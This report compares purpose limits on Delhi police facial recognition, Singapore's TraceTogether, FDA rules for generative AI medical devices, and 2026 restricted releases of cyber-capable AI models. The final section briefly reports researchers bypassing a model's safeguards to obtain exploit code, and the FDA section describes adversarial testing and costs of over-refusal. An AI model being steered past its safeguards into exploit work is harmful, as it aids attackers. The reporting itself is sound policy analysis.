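### The system in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the home ministry told Parliament that the system operated under a Delhi Police order of 9 June 2022. The News Minute's *Explained* quotes the order's purpose as identifying "suspected individuals or known criminals". The police therefore authorized their own use of the system for criminal investigations, more than four years after the court's trial and two years after the riots. India's 2023 data protection law does not provide an outside check, because it gives government agencies broad exemptions.

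In February 2026 Shah opened a command centre at police headquarters, with 2,100 AI-enabled cameras working. The police planned to add 10,000 cameras to a network that already had more than 15,000 older ones. Officials have given different sizes for the network's database, from "over 20,000" known criminals to about 300,000 records in the same year. Patriot's *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across Delhi under Safe City Project* puts it at about 350,000.

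In July 2026 the police used the system at a large student protest over leaked exam papers, led by the Cockroach Janta Party. *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that they put four facial recognition units at the entrances and exits of the protest site, Jantar Mantar. Police sources said the units looked only for wanted people and known offenders, to stop them from exploiting the protest.

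The police gave the Supreme Court a fuller defence in August, in an affidavit reported by Roy in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. They called the measure legitimate and proportionate, and said the system did not create profiles of everyone present or collect peaceful protesters' personal information unless they had a criminal record. The software must scan every face to find matches, so the police were in effect promising not to keep the scans that did not match. They said they had identified 2,873 people with criminal records between 20 and 26 July, and that their files covered only people accused of serious offences. But their own breakdown lists 1,884 of the 2,873, about two-thirds, under "other" laws, after the categories for murder, rape, robbery, drugs and similar crimes.

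The Indian Express looked up 205 of the people with the most serious charges in police, jail and court records. At least 25 of them (12%) had been in jail when the system placed them at the protest, according to Patrika (2026), a Hindi-language news outlet that summarised the check. The true error rate is probably higher, because jail records can reveal a wrong match only if the person named was in jail at the time. If a third of the people on file with such charges were in jail that week, 25 impossible matches would suggest about 75 wrong matches in total.

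The police say officers will verify in person that someone was there before acting on a match. This is a sensible safeguard, but the police gave the Supreme Court the figure of 2,873 before making those checks. On 1 September the court closed the criminal cases against the protesters and let the police open a new one against those 2,873 people, limited to injury and damage to property. A lawyer pointed out that the list showed only that they had apparently been present, and the chief justice said, "We don't say they are offenders", according to the Supreme Court Observer's *SC quashes Jantar Mantar protest FIRs across India*.

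The broader challenge concerns whether the police may scan crowds at all. A. A. Rahim, a member of Parliament's upper house, asked the Supreme Court to stop indiscriminate biometric surveillance of peaceful gatherings until Parliament authorises and regulates it. Rahim says in his petition that the police had previously presented the technology as a way to trace missing people and identify the dead, according to The Pioneer's *SC agrees to hear plea on facial recognition at Jantar Mantar* (2026). A separate petition in the Delhi High Court concerns officers who filmed protesters continuously. Rahim has a strong legal argument, because the Supreme Court held in 2017 that any state intrusion on privacy needs a basis in law, and an internal police order is a weak basis. Meanwhile, the police are expanding the system. In October they were planning AI-equipped riot vans and another network of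 facial recognition cameras, according to McConvey's *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* (2026).

### TraceTogether and the promise of 2020

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 as a phone app, and later offered a small token for people who did not want to use a phone. Nearby devices exchanged temporary codes over Bluetooth and kept them for 25 days. If someone tested positive for Covid-19, they uploaded their log to the health ministry, which could decode it and contact the people they had been near. The system did not record location, but a companion system, SafeEntry, recorded people's visits to shops, offices and other venues.

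Ministers tried to reassure the many people who worried about privacy. On 8 June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the government's digital programmes, said that the data was "purely for contact tracing. Period." But his promise could not legally override Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code, which already let the police demand any data relevant to an investigation, much as a general subpoena power gives US drug agents access to prescription records.

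By the autumn the government said that at least 70% of the population should join the contact-tracing programme before the country could move to the next stage of reopening. The share was about 50% in early December and passed 70% on 21 December, as the opposition leader Pritam Singh (2021) told Parliament.

Two weeks later, on 4 January 2021, a member of Parliament asked whether the police could use the data. Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, replied that the code let them obtain "any data, including TraceTogether (TT) data" (Tan 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* notes that the police could also obtain data from SafeEntry and from BluePass, a contact-tracing device made for migrant workers.

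The next day Balakrishnan told Parliament that the police had already used the data once, in a murder investigation. By then 78% of residents had joined, according to Mothership (2021). According to press reports reposted by the blog If Only Singaporeans (2021), the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the police would use discretion in asking for the data, though the law did not require them to.

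Balakrishnan said he had forgotten about the code when he made his promise. The Workers' Party (2021), the main opposition party, asked why nobody else in the government had corrected him for months. Balakrishnan later said he learned of the problem in late October, after a member of the public asked about it. The government therefore kept urging people to join for about two months after it knew the promise was wrong. There is no proof that it stayed silent to protect the sign-up figures, but many people who joined in December did so believing the promise was true.

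### The February 2021 law

On 8 January the government admitted its error and promised a law, in MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), a notice now on the website of the digital development ministry. Parliament passed it on 2 February under an urgent procedure. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) says that the aim was to give legal force to ministers' assurances that police would use the data only for serious offences. The law overrides the general power in the Criminal Procedure Code and permits police use for seven categories of offence:

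- crimes involving dangerous weapons or corrosive substances
- terrorism
- crimes in which a victim is killed or seriously hurt
- drug trafficking that carries the death penalty
- escape from custody, where the person is likely to cause imminent harm
- kidnapping
- serious sexual offences

An official or contractor who uses or discloses the data for anything else faces up to two years in prison, a fine of up to S$20,000, or both. The law also required the government to stop collecting the data and delete it once it was no longer needed for the pandemic response.

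Ministers defended keeping some police access to the data. TODAY's *TraceTogether data use* (2021) reports that Balakrishnan took full responsibility for the error but said it would be "unconscionable" to inhibit police work. The argument for access is that a government should not refuse to look at data it holds that could help find a kidnapped child. The counter-argument is that people supply honest data only if they trust the limits on its use, and that an infected person who leaves the token at home could also cause deaths. The data was also of uncertain value to detectives, because a suspect could switch off the app or leave the token behind.

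The Workers' Party would have preferred to exclude the police entirely, but voted for the bill because it narrowed the existing power. In May 2020, Australia's parliament had already made it a crime to use data from the national contact-tracing app for almost any other purpose, including ordinary police investigations.

Singapore began requiring people to use the TraceTogether app or token to enter many public places in May 2021, after the limits on police access had come into force. In February 2023, as it wound down its pandemic measures, the government announced that it had deleted the identifiable data from TraceTogether and SafeEntry, except the data that the police had obtained in the murder case.

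### Why only one use was narrowed by law

When the judges in Delhi first gave permission for the software, they named a purpose, set a two-week limit and asked for a report on the results. But they were deciding a case about lost children, and they did not prohibit other uses. Once the police had the software, nobody had the job of approving further uses, so the police could widen the purpose themselves, first in practice and then through the 2022 order.

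In Singapore, TraceTogether's purpose came from ministers' promises and a privacy statement, not from a court or regulator. Their wording was far more absolute than the Delhi court's. The police could still take the data without anyone widening that purpose, because they already had the power to do so. The new law ended their discretion, and since February 2021 they have had no lawful way to get the records when investigating an ordinary theft.

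The outcomes probably differed mainly because Singapore's government needed people to cooperate. Contact tracing fails if people leave their tokens at home, so public anger threatened the system. Delhi's cameras scan people whether or not they trust the police. Protesters can cover their faces, but they cannot make the system fail by withdrawing from it.

A second reason is that the breach was clear in Singapore, where people could replay a minister's promise and compare it with a colleague's answer in Parliament seven months later. No Indian minister had made a comparable promise to the public in Delhi. Press investigations and information requests gradually revealed the wider use of facial recognition there, and the government never accepted that it had done anything wrong.

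Singapore's police also gave up very little under the law, because they had used the data once and it was temporary by design. Delhi's police had used facial recognition in more than 750 riot cases by 2022, and a strict law could have cast doubt on much of that work. Singapore's ruling party could pass a law in a day, but India's government also had the votes for much of this period, so the lack of a law there reflects a political choice.

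Singapore's fix was still partial. People had joined on the promise that their data would be used only for contact tracing, but the law gave the police clear authority to use it in serious cases. Engineers could have avoided the question by designing the system so that the government had no contact data to hand over. The contact-tracing system that Apple and Google released in 2020 matched contacts on users' own phones, so health authorities held no central list of who had met whom. The EU's closed-loop rule for driver warnings works in much the same way. But with the Apple and Google system, officials cannot phone an infected person's contacts because they do not know who those people are. Singapore's government chose a central system partly for that reason.

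## Generative AI and the limits of an approved purpose

Police officers in Delhi decided to use software meant for finding missing children on protesters, but a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can go beyond its stated purpose without anyone deciding that it should. In a single conversation, a user can ask one how to sleep better, whether a mole looks cancerous and whether an employer may sack someone for being ill. The FDA mostly leaves sleep advice alone as a wellness matter, but software that gives an opinion on the mole could be a medical device. The question about the employer falls outside device law.

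Intended use is a workable basis for regulation when a product can do only a few things. Apple's electrocardiogram app can label a recording in three ways, and users cannot make it assess a rash. A company that builds a product on a language model can also state a narrow purpose, but the model will still respond to most other questions unless the company adds controls to prevent it.

In a 2024 paper for its digital health advisory committee, the FDA wrote that without adequate controls, uncertainty about a generative product's output can make it hard to tell where the intended use ends, and so whether the product is a medical device. Many such products also share a foundation model, a general-purpose model that companies adapt to particular tasks. The agency gave the example of one model used in both a tool that finds tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology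 report.

American officials can treat a product's design as evidence of its intended use, so the FDA could in principle argue that a chatbot that will diagnose anyone is meant for diagnosis. It has not taken that position on general-purpose chatbots, which MedTech Dive says do not currently fall under its authority. People still use them for health. In a study that a researcher cited at an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, nearly a quarter of people who used language models said they had used one for mental health.

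### The January guidance on decision support

On 6 January 2026, the day it relaxed its wellness policy, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support, software that is exempt from review because a clinician can check its advice. In 2022 the agency had generally expected the software to offer several options, not one specific recommendation. According to *Digital Health Policy*, a summary by the law firm Foley, the FDA now does not intend to enforce its rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. This seems sensible, because the old approach gave makers a reason to add worse options to a good one.

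One of the FDA's examples is software that drafts a treatment plan, including possible drugs, for a patient with cognitive impairment. The agency would not regulate this software as long as a clinician reviews, revises and finalises the plan. It would regulate the software if the software also analysed the patient's PET scan.

Many language models accept images. A maker that relies on the guidance may therefore have to block doctors from uploading scans, because instructions not to upload them would leave the function in place. A maker also cannot rely on the guidance for a chatbot that advises patients, even if it runs on the same model and gives the same answers as a doctor's version. The FDA regards software that gives patients individual diagnoses or treatment recommendations as a device it should regulate.

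### The August discussion paper

On 18 August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper containing 26 questions. The paper is not binding, and it leaves open whether the agency's current legal powers would cover the ideas in it.

The FDA proposes to judge each function of a product by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information without directing anyone, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone.

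Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) repeats some of the FDA's examples of how risk varies. When software only gives advice, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, but telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital carries a lot. When software acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Makers of riskier functions would have to supply more evidence.

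For chatbots, the most useful idea in the paper is that the substance of an answer matters more than its wording. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that a specific, personal answer can direct a patient even if it avoids words such as "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a chat can begin with general information and become more directive, so the FDA is considering how to assess whole conversations. This focus on substance seems inconsistent with the January wellness guidance, under which a company can often avoid review by not naming a disease.

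The FDA would test a generative product somewhat as medicine tests doctors, first with standard exams and then in realistic or real settings. One of the ten proposed exam topics is whether the software stays within its scope. Testers would try to make it go beyond that scope with adversarial prompts, emotional manipulation and long conversations, and would also mark it down for refusing too much. Because they would test the finished product, not the foundation model alone, a pass would apply to one configuration and might not hold after an update.

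Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not help a company work out whether its function is a device, or explain how the two scales relate to the FDA's three risk classes. The first gap is serious because companies need to know a chatbot's status before any of the proposed tests apply to it. Lenz adds that the FDA does not discuss how a maker should specify what a product with open-ended outputs is supposed to do, and nobody can set a pass mark without that specification.

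### The TEMPO pilot

When the FDA published the paper, it was already letting some products reach patients before authorisation, through a pilot called TEMPO. The pilot runs alongside ACCESS, a scheme in which the agency that runs Medicare makes recurring payments for managing conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain, depression and anxiety. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* explains that a company can ask the FDA not to enforce certain rules while it supplies its device within ACCESS. These can include the requirement for authorisation before sale and the federal rules on informed consent and ethical review of research.

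The FDA (2026) announced the pilot's first participant on 22 July. The Next Web's *The FDA just picked its first company to sell an unauthorised device* identifies it as Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors. By early September the pilot also included Cadence, Limbic and SonderMind, according to Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026). Limbic provides cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, through phone calls with an AI voice. The law firm Steptoe says the FDA has not authorised any AI device for mental health, so Limbic's service can reach patients before any comparable product has passed a review.

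The pilot has stricter limits than the wellness policy. The FDA expects to choose about ten American companies in each of four clinical areas. It excludes devices that could pose a serious risk, and clinicians must supervise the treatment. The protection does not cover the same device when a company offers it outside ACCESS, which makes the pilot one of the few recent schemes to tie an exemption to a particular use. The FDA also expects participants to report data and eventually apply for authorisation.

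The evidence from the pilot may be weak, however. The FDA suggests that applicants supply performance goals and a statistical plan but does not ask for a comparison group. Many people with depression improve without treatment, so results from Limbic's patients alone could make the service look better than it is. Critics also object that the companies largely set their own safety limits.

### Britain's AI Airlock

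The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, runs the AI Airlock programme, in which companies and officials work through regulatory problems using real products. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes a workshop on 5 February 2026 about the scope of intended purpose. Participants included people from the regulator, the NHS, companies, universities and patient groups. They discussed two products based on language models, without testing any software, and tried to say at what point each would become a medical device or need stricter regulation.

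TORTUS listens to consultations and writes the clinical notes. Its maker has registered it in the lowest risk class without an outside assessment, as the rules allow. It would probably move up a class if it began to support diagnosis or treatment decisions, but the participants found it hard to say exactly where note-taking ends. They also worried about a "reliance bias paradox", in which doctors check the notes less carefully as the notes become more accurate, weakening any safeguard that depends on those checks.

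The other product was Nu, a health coach from the online clinic Numan, which treats Nu as a wellness tool and not a medical device. Numan wanted to add personal explanations of blood test results. The participants thought Nu might become a medical device once it interpreted an individual's medical data, or claimed to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. They also thought context mattered, since advice to walk 10,000 steps a day would be lifestyle advice for most people but might be medical advice for a patient taking an obesity drug.

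Their test for the wording of answers is less convincing. They felt that "You have this disease" was medical advice but that "You may have this disease" was not, because it left the decision to the user. A developer could turn one sentence into the other with a single instruction to the model. The distinction also fits poorly with the MHRA's explanation, in the same report, that an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis when the user is not a professional. The FDA's focus on the substance of an answer is better here.

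The participants asked the MHRA for clearer thresholds between direct and indirect diagnosis, and for a way to report devices that people use outside their purpose. They also wanted it to reconsider self-registration, because companies can present it as a mark of quality. They advised makers to build in technical limits, such as switching off diagnostic answers in non-clinical tools, and to avoid names like "Clinical Companion" for them.

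Their most original proposal was a "disqualification statement", in which the maker of a non-medical product would publish its reasons for thinking the product is not a medical device and explain how it prevents function creep. The MHRA could not enforce such statements, and its report does not set policy. Even so, outsiders could compare a published statement with the product's behaviour, much as Singaporeans could compare a minister's promise with what the police were doing.

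### A diabetes chatbot and a question about blood pressure

The UpDoc app adjusts insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the FDA cleared it in December 2025, and the company announced the clearance the following June, calling UpDoc the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models. Patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text. The language model handles the conversation, and a fixed algorithm calculates each dose from a plan that the patient's doctor has set.

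The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists usability studies and software documentation as evidence, but no clinical studies. The US health department nevertheless told MedTech Dive in September that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI device. Whether both accounts are compatible depends on how the FDA sees the conversation feature. In its 2024 paper, the agency counted a device as generative AI if the technology was integral to the device's output or functionality. UpDoc's language model runs the conversations, but it does not set the dose, and patients can enter their data by hand instead of talking to it.

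Suppose a patient tells a diabetes app that she has felt dizzy since starting a new blood pressure tablet, and asks whether to stop taking it. Under UpDoc's design, if the doctor's plan covers dizziness, the app may either change the insulin dose or lock itself and tell her to get medical help. If the plan doesn't cover it, the app always locks. The question about the tablet is harder, because the software has to recognise that the question is out of scope and decline to answer. A less careful app might tell her to halve the tablet.

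The app's maker would be responsible under device law, even if another company had built the language model. The FDA is considering letting model developers file confidential information about their models, which app makers could cite in their applications, but Hall Render notes that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The app maker would still have to show that its own product was safe. Its contract could require the developer to warn it of updates. A court hearing a claim for damages might divide the blame differently. The doctor who prescribed the app for diabetes would have had little chance to prevent the advice.

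One stray answer would probably not give the app a new intended use. A maker's knowledge that clinicians use its product in unapproved ways does not by itself create a new intended use, but that protection applies to use by health professionals. Patients' behaviour can count against a maker, as it did when the FDA pointed to Whoop customers who were monitoring their hypertension. The FDA would have a stronger case if the app's maker read hundreds of similar answers in its logs and did nothing about them.

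The rules are clearer if the maker deliberately adds blood pressure advice or advertises it. In its letter clearing UpDoc, the FDA (2025) says that a major change in intended use, or a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, requires a new application. Selling the changed product without one would be illegal. The agency also approved a list of future changes in advance, including new insulin products, more languages and new ways to enter data. The list allows new dosing features, such as adjustments for meals, as long as the same inputs always produce the same dose and the core clinical decisions do not change. It does not cover treating another condition.

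The hardest case is an update by the model's developer that makes the app more likely to answer questions about blood pressure. The app company has not decided to change the app's purpose, and the filing rules seem to be written for changes that a maker plans itself. The FDA has asked the public how makers should detect and evaluate such updates but has not proposed a rule.

The maker could detect the change by rerunning its scope tests whenever the model changes, or every night, as Innolitics suggested to the FDA in 2024. This would catch new answers to questions the testers had thought of. To find new answers to other questions, someone has to read real conversations, and a small sample may miss them. If the app gave out-of-scope advice in 100 of its 50,000 conversations a month, a clinician who read 200 at random would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing an example. Reading about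 1,500 would raise the chance to 95%.

A program that searched every conversation for drugs outside the treatment plan would be cheaper, though someone would have to test it too. Complaints and customer reviews may also help. But participants in the British workshop doubted that patients would notice when a product had gone beyond its tested purpose, and suggested that outside clinicians could act as "smoke detectors".

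If the app refuses to discuss the tablet, the patient can ask a general-purpose chatbot, which will probably answer. The workshop participants recognized that strict limits could drive people away from regulated products, and recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. That restriction would be hard to enforce and would deprive people of a lot of useful information. But without it, the most careful apps may lose patients to chatbots that no device regulator has reviewed.

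### Flexibility or evidence first

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health care providers and companies had sent in hundreds of comments on the FDA's paper by the time the comment period closed on 19 October. In its comment, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports the two scales but wants objective criteria and worked examples. It fears that a small difference in how a company describes its product could bring a much heavier burden, leading companies to design around the categories rather than the risk. It also argues that a function is not riskier just because a patient uses it. A tool that prepares information for a later appointment is safer than one that recommends changing a drug immediately.

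Pennic (2026) reports in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* that the telehealth industry's lobby group asked for manufacturer accountability, joint federal and state trial schemes, and wider use of change plans agreed in advance.

Industry's main argument for flexibility is that companies should be able to gather some evidence after sale instead of before. The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells help with FDA applications, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before sale examines one version of the software in one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Companies must also pay for these studies before they have any revenue, a problem that contributed to Kintsugi's closure.

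Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomes the attention to monitoring but told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose and that vendors do not always keep their products working well. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health. That would mean regulating chatbots by how people use them rather than by what their makers intended, which is probably the only way to reach general-purpose models. It could also bring a very large number of ordinary products under FDA oversight.

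Monitoring works best when mistakes show up quickly and can be corrected, as with a bad suggestion about poison ivy. If an app's advice leads a patient to halve her blood pressure tablet, she may feel better for months before having a stroke, and nothing in the app's records would connect the stroke to the advice. The case for requiring evidence before sale is therefore strongest for advice whose harm is severe and delayed, and the FDA could use its scale of harm to decide which products must meet that requirement. Monitoring also depends on someone acting on the results, but Whoop kept its blood pressure feature on sale after the FDA objected to it.

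The FDA may not make the trade. Lenz notes that the agency has said data collected after sale could fill gaps in the evidence, but has been reluctant to accept this in practice. Formal guidance could be years away. The agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued the key guidance years later, according to Covington. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive, and until formal guidance arrives, many companies are keeping to administrative tools and other products that do not trigger device rules.

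## Restricted release of frontier AI models in 2026

Makers of medical devices generally have to state an intended use, but American law has no similar requirement for companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models because the models were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave them first to people who defend computer systems. Such restricted release is probably the closest AI has come to approval for a protective purpose, though the companies mostly approved users rather than uses, and said early on that they planned to give more people access.

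### Why defenders went first

Most large programs contain flaws that could let an intruder in. A company trying to repair its own product and a criminal trying to attack it may both send an AI model the same request to find them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". Refusing such requests hinders the company's repairs, but always complying helps the criminal.

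Developers had mostly tried to prevent misuse by training models to decline harmful requests and by running classifiers, smaller programs that scan requests and answers for signs of misuse. Both methods also block some legitimate work. Trusted access keeps the limits in place for the public and loosens them for people who have verified their identity.

The companies also thought they had little time. OpenAI expected many models with similar skills to be widely available soon, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. Restricting release could not keep these skills from attackers for long, but it could let defenders find and repair flaws first. Anthropic calls this a "head start" on its programme's page, *Project Glasswing*.

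The two companies disagreed about how many defenders to admit. In April about 40 organisations were getting Anthropic's model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, while OpenAI was planning for thousands of people and hundreds of teams. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Anthropic was choosing organisations whose software many others depend on. A small group like that is easier to monitor, but it leaves out the small firm that looks after a local hospital's network. OpenAI's approach can reach that firm but relies more heavily on identity checks, which establish who someone is but give little indication of what they will do.

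### OpenAI's trusted access programme

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. Everyone still had to follow rules against stealing data, making malware and testing systems without authorisation. OpenAI justified the pilot with the arguments above and set aside $10 million in credits for defenders. It published no test of whether the identity checks would keep attackers out.

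OpenAI first expanded the programme on 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced its own restricted model. It opened access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added tiers (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). People in the highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's general model that refused legitimate security work less often and had some added skills, such as analysing compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI at first limited this model to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

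OpenAI said it believed its safeguards reduced the risk enough for broad release of its ordinary models, but that more permissive models needed tighter control. The figures it gave were mainly about benefits, such as the more than 3,000 serious flaws that its code-scanning tool had contributed to fixing. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first participants, mostly banks and technology companies. It also said that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK government's AI Security Institute now had GPT-5.4-Cyber and would evaluate its abilities and safeguards. The two bodies were therefore still testing the model after OpenAI had announced who could have it.

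OpenAI took the same approach to biology in April, because knowledge used to design drugs may also help someone make a weapon. It offered GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, only to approved organisations.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on 7 May, described three levels of access to the company's next model. In one example, a defender wanted to reproduce a published flaw to check a repair. The standard model declined to write the code. The trusted-access version wrote it but would not run it against a live target, and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber did both. OpenAI said that GPT‑5.5‑Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than GPT‑5.5, only more permissive.

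In June OpenAI let approved security vendors use the trusted-access version of GPT-5.5 in their products, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). The vendors' customers could then benefit from the model without being verified themselves.

OpenAI reorganised the tiers on 10 August under the name Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) gave the most detailed evidence so far. Daybreak Blue removed the classifier-style guardrails from GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's main general model at the time, while Daybreak Red offered a new specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. In an internal test, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced security requests, compared with 57.3% for its predecessor, 1.5% for Sol and 2% for Sol with Blue access. Blue access therefore made almost no difference for this kind of request, and was useful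 mainly for more routine defensive work.

These figures address the complaint that defenders kept getting refusals, but they don't measure how often an attacker could get into the Red tier. OpenAI also reported using the new model to find flaws in widely used software, including a serious one in the Chrome browser that Google then fixed. It rated the model "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating dangerous abilities. The top rating is "Critical".

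### Tighter limits for Astra

Three days before announcing the Daybreak tiers, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for a forthcoming model, Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model could, given suitable tools and access, find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, all without step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive the rating, which required stronger safeguards before release.

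Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol but not on Astra. A tier's access can therefore shrink when a stronger model arrives, which is unusual among the cases in this report.

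By late November the programme's help page, published by OpenAI, described these levels:

| Level | Who can have it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any eligible customer | General models, including Astra, with ordinary safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on general models including Astra |
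| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a separate approval | A newer specialised model |

An individual applying for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval. OpenAI first said it would require the security keys from 1 September, and later gave existing members until 1 October. Organisations may have to describe their security work and the workspace they plan to use.

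Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell access, pass it to outsiders or build it into a product for customers, though a separate partner programme exists for that. The reduced refusals are normally off by default, and an administrator can limit them to particular staff and projects.

These conditions limit what the model may be used for, as a device's indications for use do, and OpenAI monitors use to enforce them. But the model cannot easily detect whether a user has permission to test a given system, so OpenAI relies partly on signed statements from its customers.

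### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not put it on general sale. It gave the model to the members of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, to use for securing software. To support the restriction, Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the case for holding the model back.

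On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, to the original group of roughly 50. Anthropic said each new organisation had to meet its security requirements before joining. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. This was good evidence that the model was useful to defenders, but it did not show whether vetted access was secure.

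In the same announcement, Anthropic said it wanted to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone, but that this would need very robust safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built. A week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. The new Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing by then.

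The two statements are hard to reconcile. Anthropic may have been close to finishing the safeguards, since it says it doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch. It also says the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat them. None had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses the safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks. That is much better evidence than the first Glasswing announcements offered, but an organisation reading the 2 June post would probably not have expected a public release within a week.

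### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an order on AI security on the day Glasswing expanded. It told agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had reportedly asked for 90 days. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that the agencies had 60 days to devise a classified test for which models the framework covers, and that the National Security Agency would make the final decision. Developers and officials would choose the trusted partners together.

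Hayes, Jolson and colleagues write in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the order does not penalize companies that decline to take part or let the government block a release. They point out that companies that sell to the federal government may still feel pressure to join, even though participation is voluntary. Since a partner phase usually follows the government's review, the public could wait longer than 30 days. Some analysts they cite worry that officials could use their role in choosing partners against companies they dislike.

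The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing one, but this does not remove powers the government holds under other laws. Singapore's ministers had similarly found that a promise about TraceTogether contact-tracing data did not override the police's existing powers.

### Export controls on Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Export controls usually restrict what companies send abroad, but this order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order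 an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that if regulators recalled every product on that basis, nearly all new releases would stop. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

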